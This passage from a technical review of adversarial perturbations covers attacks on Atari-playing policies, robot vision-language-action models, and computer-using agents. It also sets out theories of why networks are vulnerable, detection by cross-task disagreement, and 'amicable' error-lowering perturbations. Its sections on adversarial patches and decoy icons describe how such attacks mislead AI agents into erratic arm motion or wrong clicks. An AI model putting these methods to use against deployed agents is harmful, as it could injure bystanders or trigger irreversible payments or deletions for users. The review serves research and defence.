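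Ordinary processing does not reliably stop these attacks. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used through their normal browser interfaces, describe a perturbed panda as a dog. In the smaller test by Jia and colleagues, JPEG compression lowered the attack's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. The most effective of six defences, a network meant to remove perturbations, lowered it to 58.7%. The attack wasn't designed to beat any of these defences, so an adaptive attack might do better.

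A budget of 16/255 also leaves visible traces. In *Just One Moment*, most viewers noticed perturbations of this size when they compared still images with the originals. But a user who receives only the altered picture has no original to compare it with, and software that processes pictures automatically may do so without anyone looking at them.

### Agents that play games

A control policy is a model that receives an observation, such as a game screen, and chooses an action. It learns by trying actions and receiving rewards (reinforcement learning), so its training data has no correct actions for an attacker to use as y. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) instead treated the action the trained policy ranked highest as correct, and used FGSM to make that action less likely.

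Attacks on policies trained with three methods to play four Atari games often cut the score by half or more with a perturbation budget of 0.001 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale. That is about a quarter of one level on the 0 to 255 scale, so saving the frame as an ordinary image would remove the perturbation, as it would the smallest perturbations against depth estimators.

Limiting the total change instead of the largest single change made the attack stronger. The policy's input is four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values. A change of 0.001 to each adds up to about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. In Pong, where the player moves a paddle to return a ball, one such attack drew a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed on another policy trained by the same method did less damage than white-box ones, and those from a policy trained by a different method did the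 least, but even these considerably lowered the scores in most games.

Unlike a classifier's mistake on one photograph, an agent's mistake affects what it observes next. Suppose a perturbation moves a robot's hand 1 mm off course at each of 100 steps. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and the hand typically ends about 1 cm off, but if the directions are all the same, it ends 10 cm off. A good policy would normally correct the drift, but if the perturbation is still present in the next observation, it can push the hand off course again. An agent that drifts far enough may also meet situations that were missing from its training, where it acts badly even without a perturbation.

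The attacker may not need to perturb every observation, because some moments matter much more than others. In Pong, it hardly matters where the paddle moves while the ball is far away, but one wrong move as the ball arrives loses the point. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found these moments by measuring how strongly the policy prefers its best action to its worst:

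c(s) = maxₐ π(s, a) − minₐ π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. If four actions each have a probability of 0.25, then c is 0 and the attacker waits. If one action has a probability of 0.94 and the other three have 0.02 each, then c is 0.92 and the attacker perturbs the screen to make the policy choose its least probable action.

In five Atari games, perturbing about 25% of the time steps reduced the score as much as perturbing all of them. The white-box attack changed each pixel by at most 0.007, or just under two levels out of 255. Action recognisers also have weak frames, but the timing in Atari depends on the game rather than on which frames a network's filters skip.

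Lin and colleagues also steered agents towards a chosen state. They trained a network to predict future screens, used it to plan a series of actions, and perturbed each screen so that the agent took the planned action. In three of the five games, this worked more than 70% of the time for states fewer than 40 steps away. It worked less often in the other two, where enemies appear at random and the network's predictions were less accurate.

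### Robots

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the bread in the basket", and outputs a robot's movements. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) attacked OpenVLA, an open model of this kind. At each step, OpenVLA outputs three values for the hand's movement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each value into 256 bins and picks one. Moving to a neighbouring bin changes the value by only about 0.007, so an attack could make every predicted bin wrong without affecting the task.

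Wang and colleagues therefore chose a loss that measures distance. For each value, it takes the average of the bins, weighted by the probability the model gives them, and compares this with the end of the range farthest from the correct action:

loss = (Σ_b p_b · b/256 − y_far)²

If the correct value is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, y_far is 1, so lowering the loss drives the robot towards the largest possible error. The perturbation is a colourful patch placed in the camera's view where it doesn't cover the robot or the objects. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise and 100% with the strongest adversarial patches.

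A patch computed on one version of OpenVLA also worked on three others trained for different tasks. These versions share an architecture and a starting model, so the result is weak evidence that the patch would work on other companies' robots. On a real arm, the attack succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials. That figure is hard to interpret without the arm's ordinary failure rate, which may not be small.

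A newer attack also works without access to the model's weights. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) made patches that look like recognisable pictures and tested them on OpenVLA. In simulation, every task failed when the attacker had the weights. Without them, the failure rate was 79.3% or 86.0%, depending on the patch, compared with 23.5% when there was no patch. A picture with no adversarial content raised the failure rate to 39.5%, so part of the damage comes from having an unfamiliar object in view. The paper also describes a demonstration on a real arm told to put bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the printed patch came into view, resumed when it was removed and stopped again when it returned. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stops, though it covers only one task.

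More dependable models might be harder to fool, so these failure rates may not apply to them. OpenVLA failed nearly a quarter of the simulated tasks even without an attack. A failure rate also doesn't indicate how dangerous the failures are. Wang and colleagues counted a simulated robot as having failed if it ran out of time, whether it had stood still or swung its arm across the room. On the real arm, they observed erratic movements, which could injure someone nearby. A robot that stops is usually safer, unless someone depends on it to keep moving.

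### Agents that use computers

A computer-using agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, then outputs the coordinates of its next click. As with the robot's bins, a small error may not matter. If the agent aims for the middle of a button 30 pixels high, the click has to move more than 15 pixels up or down to miss it. *MissClick* (2026) therefore counts an untargeted attack as successful only if the click leaves the correct region, and a targeted attack only if the click lands in a region the attacker chose. Its examples include perturbed screenshots that achieve both. Its tests of simple defences use a budget of 16/255.

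To use such an attack, someone has to control the pixels the agent receives. An advertiser or website owner usually controls only part of the screen, and the browser may rescale that part before the agent takes its screenshot. Visible decoys could be more practical. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) adds ordinary-looking icons to screenshots, and in one example a decoy draws Claude Sonnet 4.6 away from the correct place to click. Unlike small perturbations, these icons are visible to a person, but they might not look suspicious on a crowded page. A wrong click also changes the next screenshot, so one error can lead to others, and the agent may not be able to undo a payment or a deletion.

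## Why do such different tasks share the weakness?

Gradient attacks work on classifiers, depth estimators, speech recognisers and robot controllers, even though these models have different outputs and often different kinds of input. The simplest candidate explanation is that a model with many inputs adds up many tiny changes. This could apply to all of these models because it doesn't depend on class labels or pictures.

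### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the model has n inputs and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who changes every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the output by

ε × m × n

The limit on each change stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the total effect grows with n.

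A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and ε is 1/255, or one level on the 0 to 255 scale, the aligned changes move the output by 0.59. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.0015. The ratio is the square root of 150,528, or about 388. The calculation is the same whether the output is a class score, a distance in metres or the angle of a robot's wrist.

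The same arithmetic explains why training on random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on two kinds of noise, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network. Random noise almost never lines up with the weights, so training on it rarely includes the kind of change an attacker would choose.

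A clip of 32 frames has about 4.8 million inputs. With the same weights, changing every value by one level moves the output by 18.9, and changing the values in only one frame moves it by 0.59. Suppose the output is the correct label's lead over its nearest rival, and the lead is 2. An attacker then needs to change each value by about a tenth of a level if they perturb the whole clip, or by 3.4 levels if they perturb a single frame. One frame is enough at a budget of 4/255 but not at 2/255. If the model averages its frames, each frame's weights are 1/32 as large, and an attacker who perturbs one frame needs about 108 levels, a change anyone would notice in a still image.

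### Where real networks depart from the straight line

Many deep networks have layers that are linear except for a step that sets negative values to zero, so the network's slope is constant within each small region of the input space and changes from one region to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a way to find every point where the slope changes on the line between two inputs. If the linear account held exactly, a picture and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. In the paper's tests, the line between them crossed many regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. On average, the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original picture by more than 250%.

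Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that these results falsify the linear explanation's basic assumption. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and attacked them with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of the training method. Penalising large gradients during training protected networks against multi-step attacks about as well as adversarial training did.

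These findings are compatible because Sotoudeh and Thakur tested whether the slope stays constant, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether steeper networks are easier to fool. A network can be steep on average while its slope keeps changing direction. This would explain why one FGSM step could not make a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence but many small steps could.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer slope changes than ordinary ones, so straightness alone can't explain the weakness. A network that is both straight and nearly flat around each example would resist small changes well, but ordinary training doesn't reward this shape. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network can take this shape, while a linear model cannot be flat near its training examples and still give them different outputs.

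### The number of inputs

The formula ε × m × n exaggerates the effect of input size, because weights usually get smaller as the number of inputs grows. Developers set the initial weights to a typical size of about 1/√n, which keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues substitute this value and get

ε × (1/√n) × n = ε√n

They prove that vulnerability grows in this way in a wide range of untrained networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged.

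To find out whether the effect survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. This added no new information, and accuracy on clean pictures did not depend on size. But the gradients grew in proportion to √n, becoming eight times as large at 256 pixels as at 32, so the cause must lie in the networks. Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on size, but by then accuracy was starting to fall.

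This account extends easily to other tasks, because the models in question all have many inputs.

| Input | Number of values (n) | √n |
|---|---|---|
| Four frames of an Atari game | 28,224 | 168 |
| Colour picture, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 |
| Ten seconds of speech | 160,000 | 400 |
| Video clip of 32 frames | 4,816,896 | 2,195 |

With weights of size 1/√n, aligned changes to one frame of the clip move the output by about 69ε, while random noise across all 32 frames moves it by about ε. Training changes the weights, so the table doesn't rank the tasks by vulnerability. The proof also leaves out residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in many current networks.

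### Patterns that people do not use

Input size explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not what the weights have learned to respond to. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the answer but that people don't notice. They define a feature f as any number computed from the input. With labels y of −1 or 1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

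E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, even if it isn't robust. An attacker can then reverse the non-robust features without changing what people recognise in the picture.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks on pictures that looked wrongly labelled. They perturbed each training picture until an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong class, then used that class as its label. They chose the wrong class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, which might label every picture of a dog "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on clean pictures with the correct labels.

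| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the strictest test. A network that learned from the visible dogs would call a clean dog a cat and score close to zero. The new networks scored much higher, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the correct class in clean pictures.

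This also helps explain why perturbations made for one network can fool another, since two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on perturbed pictures labelled by the fixed rule. The original network's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures.

Later papers dispute what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if such patterns were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that use predictive patterns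 from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that both kinds exist, citing another researcher's perturbations that were built not to transfer and taught a new network nothing useful.

All of this evidence comes from classifiers. One could run a similar experiment for depth by perturbing photographs until a network outputs chosen wrong depth maps, training a new network on the perturbed photographs paired with those maps, and testing it on clean photographs. If the new network estimated true distances better than chance, the account would hold for measurements too. The distinction between patterns and bugs might also explain why the sounds that stop one Whisper model from transcribing did not transfer to others.

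### Decision boundaries and architecture

Another explanation is geometric. A classifier divides the input space into regions, one for each class, and an attack succeeds if a boundary lies close to the picture. In the linear picture model above, the boundary is close in the attacker's direction but out of reach in almost every other. With a lead of 0.5, it is less than one level per pixel away in the attacker's direction. Changes with random signs would have to be about 1.3 per value to reach it, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1.

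This account describes the weakness well but doesn't explain why the boundary is so close. Some theoretical work shows that closeness is hard to avoid when data spread evenly through a space with many dimensions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that photographs don't spread evenly. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other more at higher resolution, so larger pictures should, if anything, be easier to classify robustly. The account also doesn't apply directly to depth estimation or image reconstruction, whose outputs change smoothly and have no boundary to cross, so an attacker needs a small change in the input to produce a large change in the output.

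Architecture affects where a model is weak. Strides help determine which video frames are vulnerable, and the correlation layer accounts for much of the damage to one optical-flow network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that replacing strides with average pooling, which takes the mean of neighbouring values, reduces the gradients. But convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers all fail under attack, so no single design can be the common cause.

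### Features that share directions

More recently, researchers have looked for the cause inside the network. A layer with 1,000 units can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it may need to represent many more features than that. It can do so if the features' directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, because activating one feature also activates others a little.

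*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that attackers exploit this interference. Suppose 200 unrelated features each overlap by 0.03 with the direction that signals "cat". Raising each of them by 0.1 raises the "cat" signal by 0.6, although no single feature has changed much. This is the linear argument again, with features in place of pixels. The argument could apply to any network that represents features in overlapping directions, whatever its task.

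*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) uses superposition to explain why perturbations look like noise. The attacker changes many features that are connected to the target only because their directions overlap with the target's. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is "at least one causal factor". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds an explanation for why attacks transfer between models. Two models whose internal directions differ only by a rotation or reflection have the same worst perturbations.

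The review reports a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and a measure of how many features share each dimension. It also reports that adversarial training lowers this measure. It describes the evidence from deep networks as more indirect. For example, one analysis estimated interference from the network's final layer without identifying the features in earlier layers. Adversarial training also changes much else about a network, so the correlation doesn't establish a cause. A better test would change the amount of superposition while keeping the task, the data and the size of the gradients fixed.

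Superposition is compatible with the other accounts. It concerns how a network stores patterns, whereas Ilyas and colleagues describe which patterns it learns, so a network could have both problems. A speech recogniser learns nothing from photographs, so only accounts that apply to any large network, such as those based on input size or superposition, can cover both speech and vision. Vision models may share a further weakness, because many compute similar features from similar pictures. If so, one perturbation should damage several visual tasks.

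### One perturbation against several tasks

The perturbations that Xie and colleagues made for a segmenter also damaged a detector with the same backbone, which suggests that an attacker might do better to target the backbone's features than any one task's output. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, developed an attack that does this without a label or a task loss. It runs a picture through an ordinary image classifier and, over 100 steps, perturbs the picture to reduce the standard deviation of the values in one of the middle layers. No pixel value changes by more than 16 out of 255. Lu and colleagues compare this to lowering a photograph's contrast until the objects in it are hard to make out.

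For example, suppose a layer outputs the values 10, 2 and 0, and two classes take their scores from the first and second values. The first class is correct and leads by 8. An attacker who halves each value's distance from the mean of 4 changes the values to 7, 3 and 2, which cuts the lead to 4. The attacker doesn't need to know which class is correct. The same thing happens in any task that relies on the layer's largest values, whether to name an object or to outline it.

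Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on three public classifiers and tested them on detectors and segmenters. For the ImageNet pictures, they scored each model against its own output on the clean image, so an attack with no effect would score 100. Detection scores fell to 7.4 on average, compared with 11.2 for the best earlier attack, and segmentation scores fell to 16.9, compared with 21.7.

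They also tested four Google Cloud Vision services, whose models they could not inspect. The table gives results for perturbations computed on VGG-16, with the score without an attack again set to 100%.

| Service | Better of two earlier attacks | Dispersion reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Naming what is in a picture | 39% | 23% |
| Locating objects | 36.5% | 32.9% |
| Recognising explicit content | 57% | 35% |
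| Locating text | 29.9% | 20.9% |
| Reading words | 15.9% | 4.1% |

These tests used only 100 pictures from each collection, so the small difference in locating objects could be due to chance. The low scores in both columns matter more, because even the earlier attacks, which target a classifier's labels, did serious damage to tasks that don't involve those labels. Some of the harm to text may come from the visible noise alone, since letters have fine edges.

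The damage depended partly on which classifier generated the perturbations. Against Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, perturbations from VGG-16 and ResNet-152 reduced average precision on COCO to 2.5% and 2.3%, while those from Inception-v3 reduced it to 8.3%. YOLOv3, which has a different backbone, retained an average precision of 19.8 to 24.2%. Attacking the middle layers of VGG-16 did more damage than attacking the early or late ones. These results support the idea that vision models share intermediate features, but many of the models also have related architectures and overlapping training images, and the experiments cannot separate these causes.

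### Does training on several tasks help?

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argue in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that training a model on several tasks makes it more robust, even though one perturbation can damage several tasks. Their models have one shared backbone and a separate decoder for each task, and the attacker tries to raise the average loss over M tasks. The gradient of that average is the average of the tasks' gradients. If these point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the vulnerability is proportional to 1/√M.

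Real tasks are related, so Mao and colleagues extend the result to correlated gradients. If every pair has the same correlation r, the vulnerability relative to a single task is

√[(1 + (M − 1)r) / M]

With four tasks, this gives 0.5 for unrelated gradients, 0.79 for gradients with a correlation of 0.5, and 1 for identical gradients. At a correlation of 0.5, adding more tasks would never lower the value below 0.71.

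Mao and colleagues tested models on street scenes from Cityscapes and indoor scenes from Taskonomy, with up to 11 tasks, including segmentation, depth and edge detection. When the attacker targeted every task, multi-task training raised segmentation scores by up to 7 points and cut the other tasks' errors by up to 60%, compared with separate models. When the attacker targeted only the main task, segmentation scores rose by up to 6 points and errors on the non-segmentation tasks fell by up to 23%. Combining multi-task training with adversarial training also worked better than adversarial training alone.

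These are best cases, and the theory applies to only part of them. It does not cover an attacker who targets one task and can follow that task's gradient without cancellation. Any protection then has to come from what the backbone learns during training. A lower average can also hide a serious failure, since a car may crash if its depth estimates are wrong even when its segmentation is right.

Mao and colleagues also use the theory to explain why segmentation should be inherently more robust than classification, treating each pixel as a separate task. But Croce and colleagues later made an undefended segmenter mislabel nearly every pixel by changing pixel values by a single level. Neighbouring pixels belong to the same objects and pass through the same layers, so their gradients are probably too closely related to cancel out much. Mao and colleagues used 5 to 100 attack steps at a budget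 of 4/255, and the gains they reported might be smaller under SEA, the stronger test that Croce and colleagues built for segmenters.

Researchers still disagree about whether multi-task training adds robustness. In 2022, Ghamizi and colleagues disputed that it does, while *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues) described its positive effects as quite well explored. Repeating the original tests on each task separately, with the attacks now standard for segmentation, would help settle the question.

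### Disagreement between tasks as a warning

A second task can help detect attacks even if it doesn't make the first task more robust. In a street scene, the outline of a car should appear in the photograph, the depth map and the segmentation. Klingner and colleagues built a detector that checks whether the edges in all three match. It computes the structural similarity of the edges for each pair, and reports an attack if two of the three pairs fall below thresholds set on clean pictures. The researchers also trained the network to produce matching edges on clean pictures, so that a mismatch stands out more.

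With thresholds that wrongly flag 5% of clean pictures, the detector caught up to 100% of perturbed ones, depending on how strong the perturbation was. At 25 frames per second, a 5% false alarm rate means more than one false alarm a second, so a car would have to combine warnings from several frames before acting.

Klingner and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, which raises the depth and segmentation losses while keeping the edges of the two outputs consistent. These aims conflict because a perturbation that ruins both outputs usually moves their edges, and after one step restores the match, the next can break it again. This makes the detector harder to evade than one that relies only on hiding its gradients.

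A smaller attack might be harder to catch. Wong and colleagues erased single pedestrians from depth maps. If an attacker also erased a distant pedestrian from the segmentation, the two outputs would still agree, though both would match the photograph less well. The detector compares edges over the whole picture, so the loss of one small outline might not push either score below its threshold. Comparing edges region by region could catch this, but checking many regions in every frame would create more chances for false alarms, so the detector would need stricter thresholds for raising one.

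## What is an amicable perturbation, and how well does it work on image classifiers?

An amicable perturbation is a change to an input, computed to lower a model's error. It uses the same gradient as an adversarial attack, but to lower the model's loss instead of raising it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) named the procedure in *Amicable Aid* and used it to make three ordinary classifiers label almost every test image correctly. These near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the procedure needs the correct label before it can start. They tested only image classifiers but expected the idea to work in other tasks.

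### The attack in reverse

The problem differs from the attacker's by one word:

minimise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i

Kim and colleagues solve it with I-FGSM, but subtract each step instead of adding it:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − (ε/N) · sign(gₙ)

Here gₙ is the gradient of the loss at the current picture, and the same two clips follow each step. The three pixels used earlier to illustrate I-FGSM had values 120, 254 and 60 and derivatives 0.5, 0.002 and −0.03. The attack's first step, of size 2, gave 122, 255 and 58. From the same starting values, the amicable perturbation's first step gives 118, 252 and 62.

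The weak aid has a small perturbation budget and barely changes how the picture looks. The strong aid makes the picture unrecognisable to people, yet the model still labels it correctly. In one example, a VGG16 network labelled a picture "Persian cat" with a confidence of 0.43, and either aid raised the confidence to the maximum. In another, the network misclassified a proboscis monkey as a titi, and either aid corrected the label.

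The table shows accuracies from the 2021 version of the paper. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes. The competition set has 1,000 larger pictures from a 2017 contest on adversarial attacks. Kim and colleagues used these pictures to test networks trained on ImageNet.

| Pictures | Model | No aid | Weak aid | Strong aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 72.32% | 100% | 97.22% |
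| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 78.82% | 100% | 99.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 68.90% | 99.88% | 93.83% |
| Competition set | VGG16 | 80.80% | 98.90% | 96.70% |
| Competition set | ResNet50 | 93.20% | 100% | 98.00% |
| Competition set | MobileNetV2 | 89.00% | 100% | 99.70% |

Other attacks also work in reverse. Kim and colleagues adapted one that Carlini and Wagner had designed for image classifiers, which then minimises

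‖δ‖₂ + c · (p_max − p_y)

where p_y is the probability of the correct label and p_max is the highest probability of any label. The bracket becomes zero as soon as the correct label comes top, so this version corrects mistakes without making the model any surer of answers it already gets right. With c = 10,000, VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 99.96%, but its average confidence in the correct label was 0.70, slightly below the 0.71 it had without any aid.

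### What the budgets mean

The weak aid has a budget of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 13 levels out of 255, compared with the usual 8 in tests of attacks on small photographs. Kim and colleagues call the change imperceptible, but most viewers in *Just One Moment* noticed changes of up to 16 levels when they compared still images. A smaller budget would probably have been enough, since attacks with a budget of 8 levels defeat ordinary classifiers almost every time.

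The strong aid's budget doesn't really limit the perturbation. The 2021 version sets ε to 5, but the first clip keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so no value can change by more than 1. The budget matters only because dividing it by the number of steps gives the step size, which is 0.1 for 50 steps, or about 25 levels. The final version, published in 2023, uses a budget of 10 and 100 steps, which gives the same step size.

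The picture disappears because I-FGSM keeps changing pixels by 25 levels at each step, even when the model is already certain and the derivatives are tiny. Steps this large can easily overshoot, which helps explain why the strong aid is slightly less accurate than the weak one. Kim and colleagues also attribute this difference to the large changes at each step.

### Why 100% accuracy is not better recognition

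The loss contains y, so the procedure needs the correct label for every picture, including the ones the model gets wrong. In effect, the amicable aid is a targeted attack whose target is the right answer. If someone replaced y with "teapot", the same loop would push the model towards "teapot". An accuracy of 100% therefore shows how easy it is to steer the model, which earlier attacks had already shown. The procedure doesn't improve recognition, and it isn't useful for classifying pictures because the labels must already be known.

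*Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) computes one helpful perturbation per class, using a substitute for a platform's classifier. Adding the perturbation for one CIFAR-10 class to a plain white image raised the probability that the platform's classifier assigned to that class. The image contained nothing to recognise, so the perturbation itself evidently carried information about the label.

An amicable perturbation can still be useful when the person who prepares a picture knows what it shows and wants someone else's model to recognise it. Its value then depends on whether it works on models it wasn't computed for, whether it withstands later attacks and whether the same perturbation works on many pictures.

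### Transfer between models

The next table, also from the 2021 version, shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 when one model supplies the gradients and another classifies the result.

| Computed on | Tested on | No aid | Weak aid | Strong aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ResNet50 | 78.82% | 86.78% | 1.13% |
| VGG16 | MobileNetV2 | 68.90% | 75.63% | 1.51% |
| ResNet50 | VGG16 | 72.32% | 87.64% | 5.57% |
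| ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | 68.90% | 81.94% | 1.93% |
| MobileNetV2 | VGG16 | 72.32% | 86.38% | 1.93% |
| MobileNetV2 | ResNet50 | 78.82% | 89.76% | 1.04% |

Kim and colleagues describe the weak aid as highly transferable, but the second model reaches most of its accuracy without the aid. The aid adds 7 to 15 percentage points, which removes between 22% and 55% of that model's errors. The effect is real and fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that networks trained on similar pictures learn some of the same fragile patterns. The strong aid doesn't transfer, and most of its scores are close to the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes.

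Kim and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Natural pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and researchers often imagine this part as a thin surface, or manifold. Both attacks and aids push a picture off the surface, but an attack also pushes it across a decision boundary, while an aid keeps it inside the region for its correct class. Different models have similar regions near the surface, where their training pictures lie, so a picture that moves only a short way probably stays in the correct region for all of them. Far from the surface, training does not make the models' regions match.

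To support this account, Kim and colleagues estimated the distance from aided pictures to the manifold and found that it grew with the budget. This is weak evidence, because stronger random noise would also move pictures farther away. The transfer results are better evidence. A weakly aided picture of a cat still looks like a cat, so a second model can use the original content, but strong aid leaves only a pattern fitted to the first model.

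### Resistance to later attacks

An aided picture is harder to attack, but how much harder depends heavily on the attacker's budget. Kim and colleagues used 50 steps of I-FGSM to attack CIFAR-100 pictures that VGG16 had classified correctly.

| Picture | Confidence before attack | Accuracy, attack at 0.01 | Accuracy, attack at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.959 | 24.10% | 1.83% |
| Weak aid | 1.000 | 45.75% | 2.11% |
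| Strong aid | 0.988 | 90.70% | 28.84% |

The weak aid nearly doubles accuracy against an attack of size 0.01, or about 2.5 levels, but gives almost no protection against an attack as large as the aid itself. The strong aid protects much better, but only for pictures that people can no longer recognize.

Kim and colleagues attribute the resistance to the aid raising confidence and so moving the picture deeper into its region. Their own figures don't fit this well, since the weakly aided pictures have the highest confidence but fail far more often than the strongly aided ones. Step size may matter more. A search that moves every pixel by 0.1 at a time can succeed only where the region is wide enough for steps of that size, and a small attack may not be able to push the picture out from there.

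### One perturbation for many pictures

A universal amicable perturbation is harder to find than a universal attack. Suppose a pattern makes a model answer "cat" for every picture in a set with 100 equally common classes. The pattern succeeds as an attack on 99% of the pictures, but the model classifies only 1% correctly. An attack can push each picture out of its correct region in any direction, while a universal amicable perturbation has to shift all the pictures in the same way and leave each one inside its own correct region.

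Kim and colleagues searched for such patterns by averaging the gradient over many pictures. They used 1,000 CIFAR-100 pictures that VGG16 classified correctly and 1,000 that it misclassified, with two similar sets for testing. The first group starts at 100% accuracy, so a pattern can raise the model's confidence but not its accuracy. With patterns computed from 1,000 of these pictures, most new ones stayed correctly classified, although accuracy fell at larger budgets. Among misclassified pictures, only about 10 to 15% became correct.

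To make universal patterns easier to find, Kim and colleagues changed the pictures used to train the model:

1. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the training pictures vary, ordered from most to least variation.
2. Keep each picture's values along the first d directions, with d set to 500, 800 or 1,000. A CIFAR-100 picture has 3,072 values, so it has as many directions.
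3. Replace its values along the next ten directions with random noise, ten times as strong as the natural variation there.
4. Set its values along all remaining directions to zero, rebuild the picture and train the model on the result.

From the noise, the model learns to ignore directions in which real pictures hardly vary. This should make its decision boundaries perpendicular to the manifold, like walls on a floor, so that a picture moved straight off the manifold stays on the same side of the boundary.

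Models trained this way kept more of the correctly classified pictures correct, and ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 showed similar trends. The gain on misclassified pictures was small. When Kim and colleagues computed a pattern from an equal mix of correct and misclassified pictures, accuracy on those pictures rose from 50% to about 60%. On a new mix, it stayed at about 50%. A possible reason, using the wall analogy, is that if moving off the floor can't carry a correct picture across the wall, it can't carry a misclassified one back either.

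This test deserves more weight than the near-perfect scores because a universal pattern doesn't depend on the new picture's label. Any gain would have meant better recognition, but there was effectively none.

The results also weaken the case for some of the uses that Kim and colleagues propose. One is sending strongly aided pictures to a cloud service, which would classify them without revealing their content. But the sender would need both the label and the service's model. A universal pattern would remove the need for the label, but would do little for pictures that the service misclassifies. Another proposed use is hiding pictures from eavesdroppers with the strong aid, but a sender could encrypt them instead. Protecting published pictures against small attacks is more plausible, because the publisher usually knows what they show.

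### Assistive signals and beneficial perturbations

Kim and colleagues call their work the first study of the amicable aid, but related ideas are older. *Butterfly Effect* (2017) proposed training one network to generate small perturbations that either improve or degrade another network's classifications. The 2021 version of *Amicable Aid* mentions only one earlier search for error-lowering perturbations, which was meant to stop others from training models on private pictures. The 2023 version also cites Salman and colleagues and a study of "assistive signals".

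*Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers* (Pestana, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines an assistive picture as one that the model still labels correctly, but with higher confidence than the original. Strictly, this excludes pictures whose wrong labels the perturbation corrects, although the experiments include them. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, assistive perturbations raised VGG16's accuracy from 68.7% to 89.8%. Under a 40-step PGD attack of size 0.04 (about 10 levels out of 255), its accuracy was 44.4% with the assistive perturbations and 0.5% without them.

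Some of the other figures suggest that the optimisation did not fully work. ShuffleNetV2's accuracy on unattacked images fell from 80.3% to 77.6%, which is odd because the method has the correct label. MobileNetV2 scored 71.7% under PGD at 0.01 and 72.5% at 0.04, although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Stronger attacks would probably lower the resistance figures.

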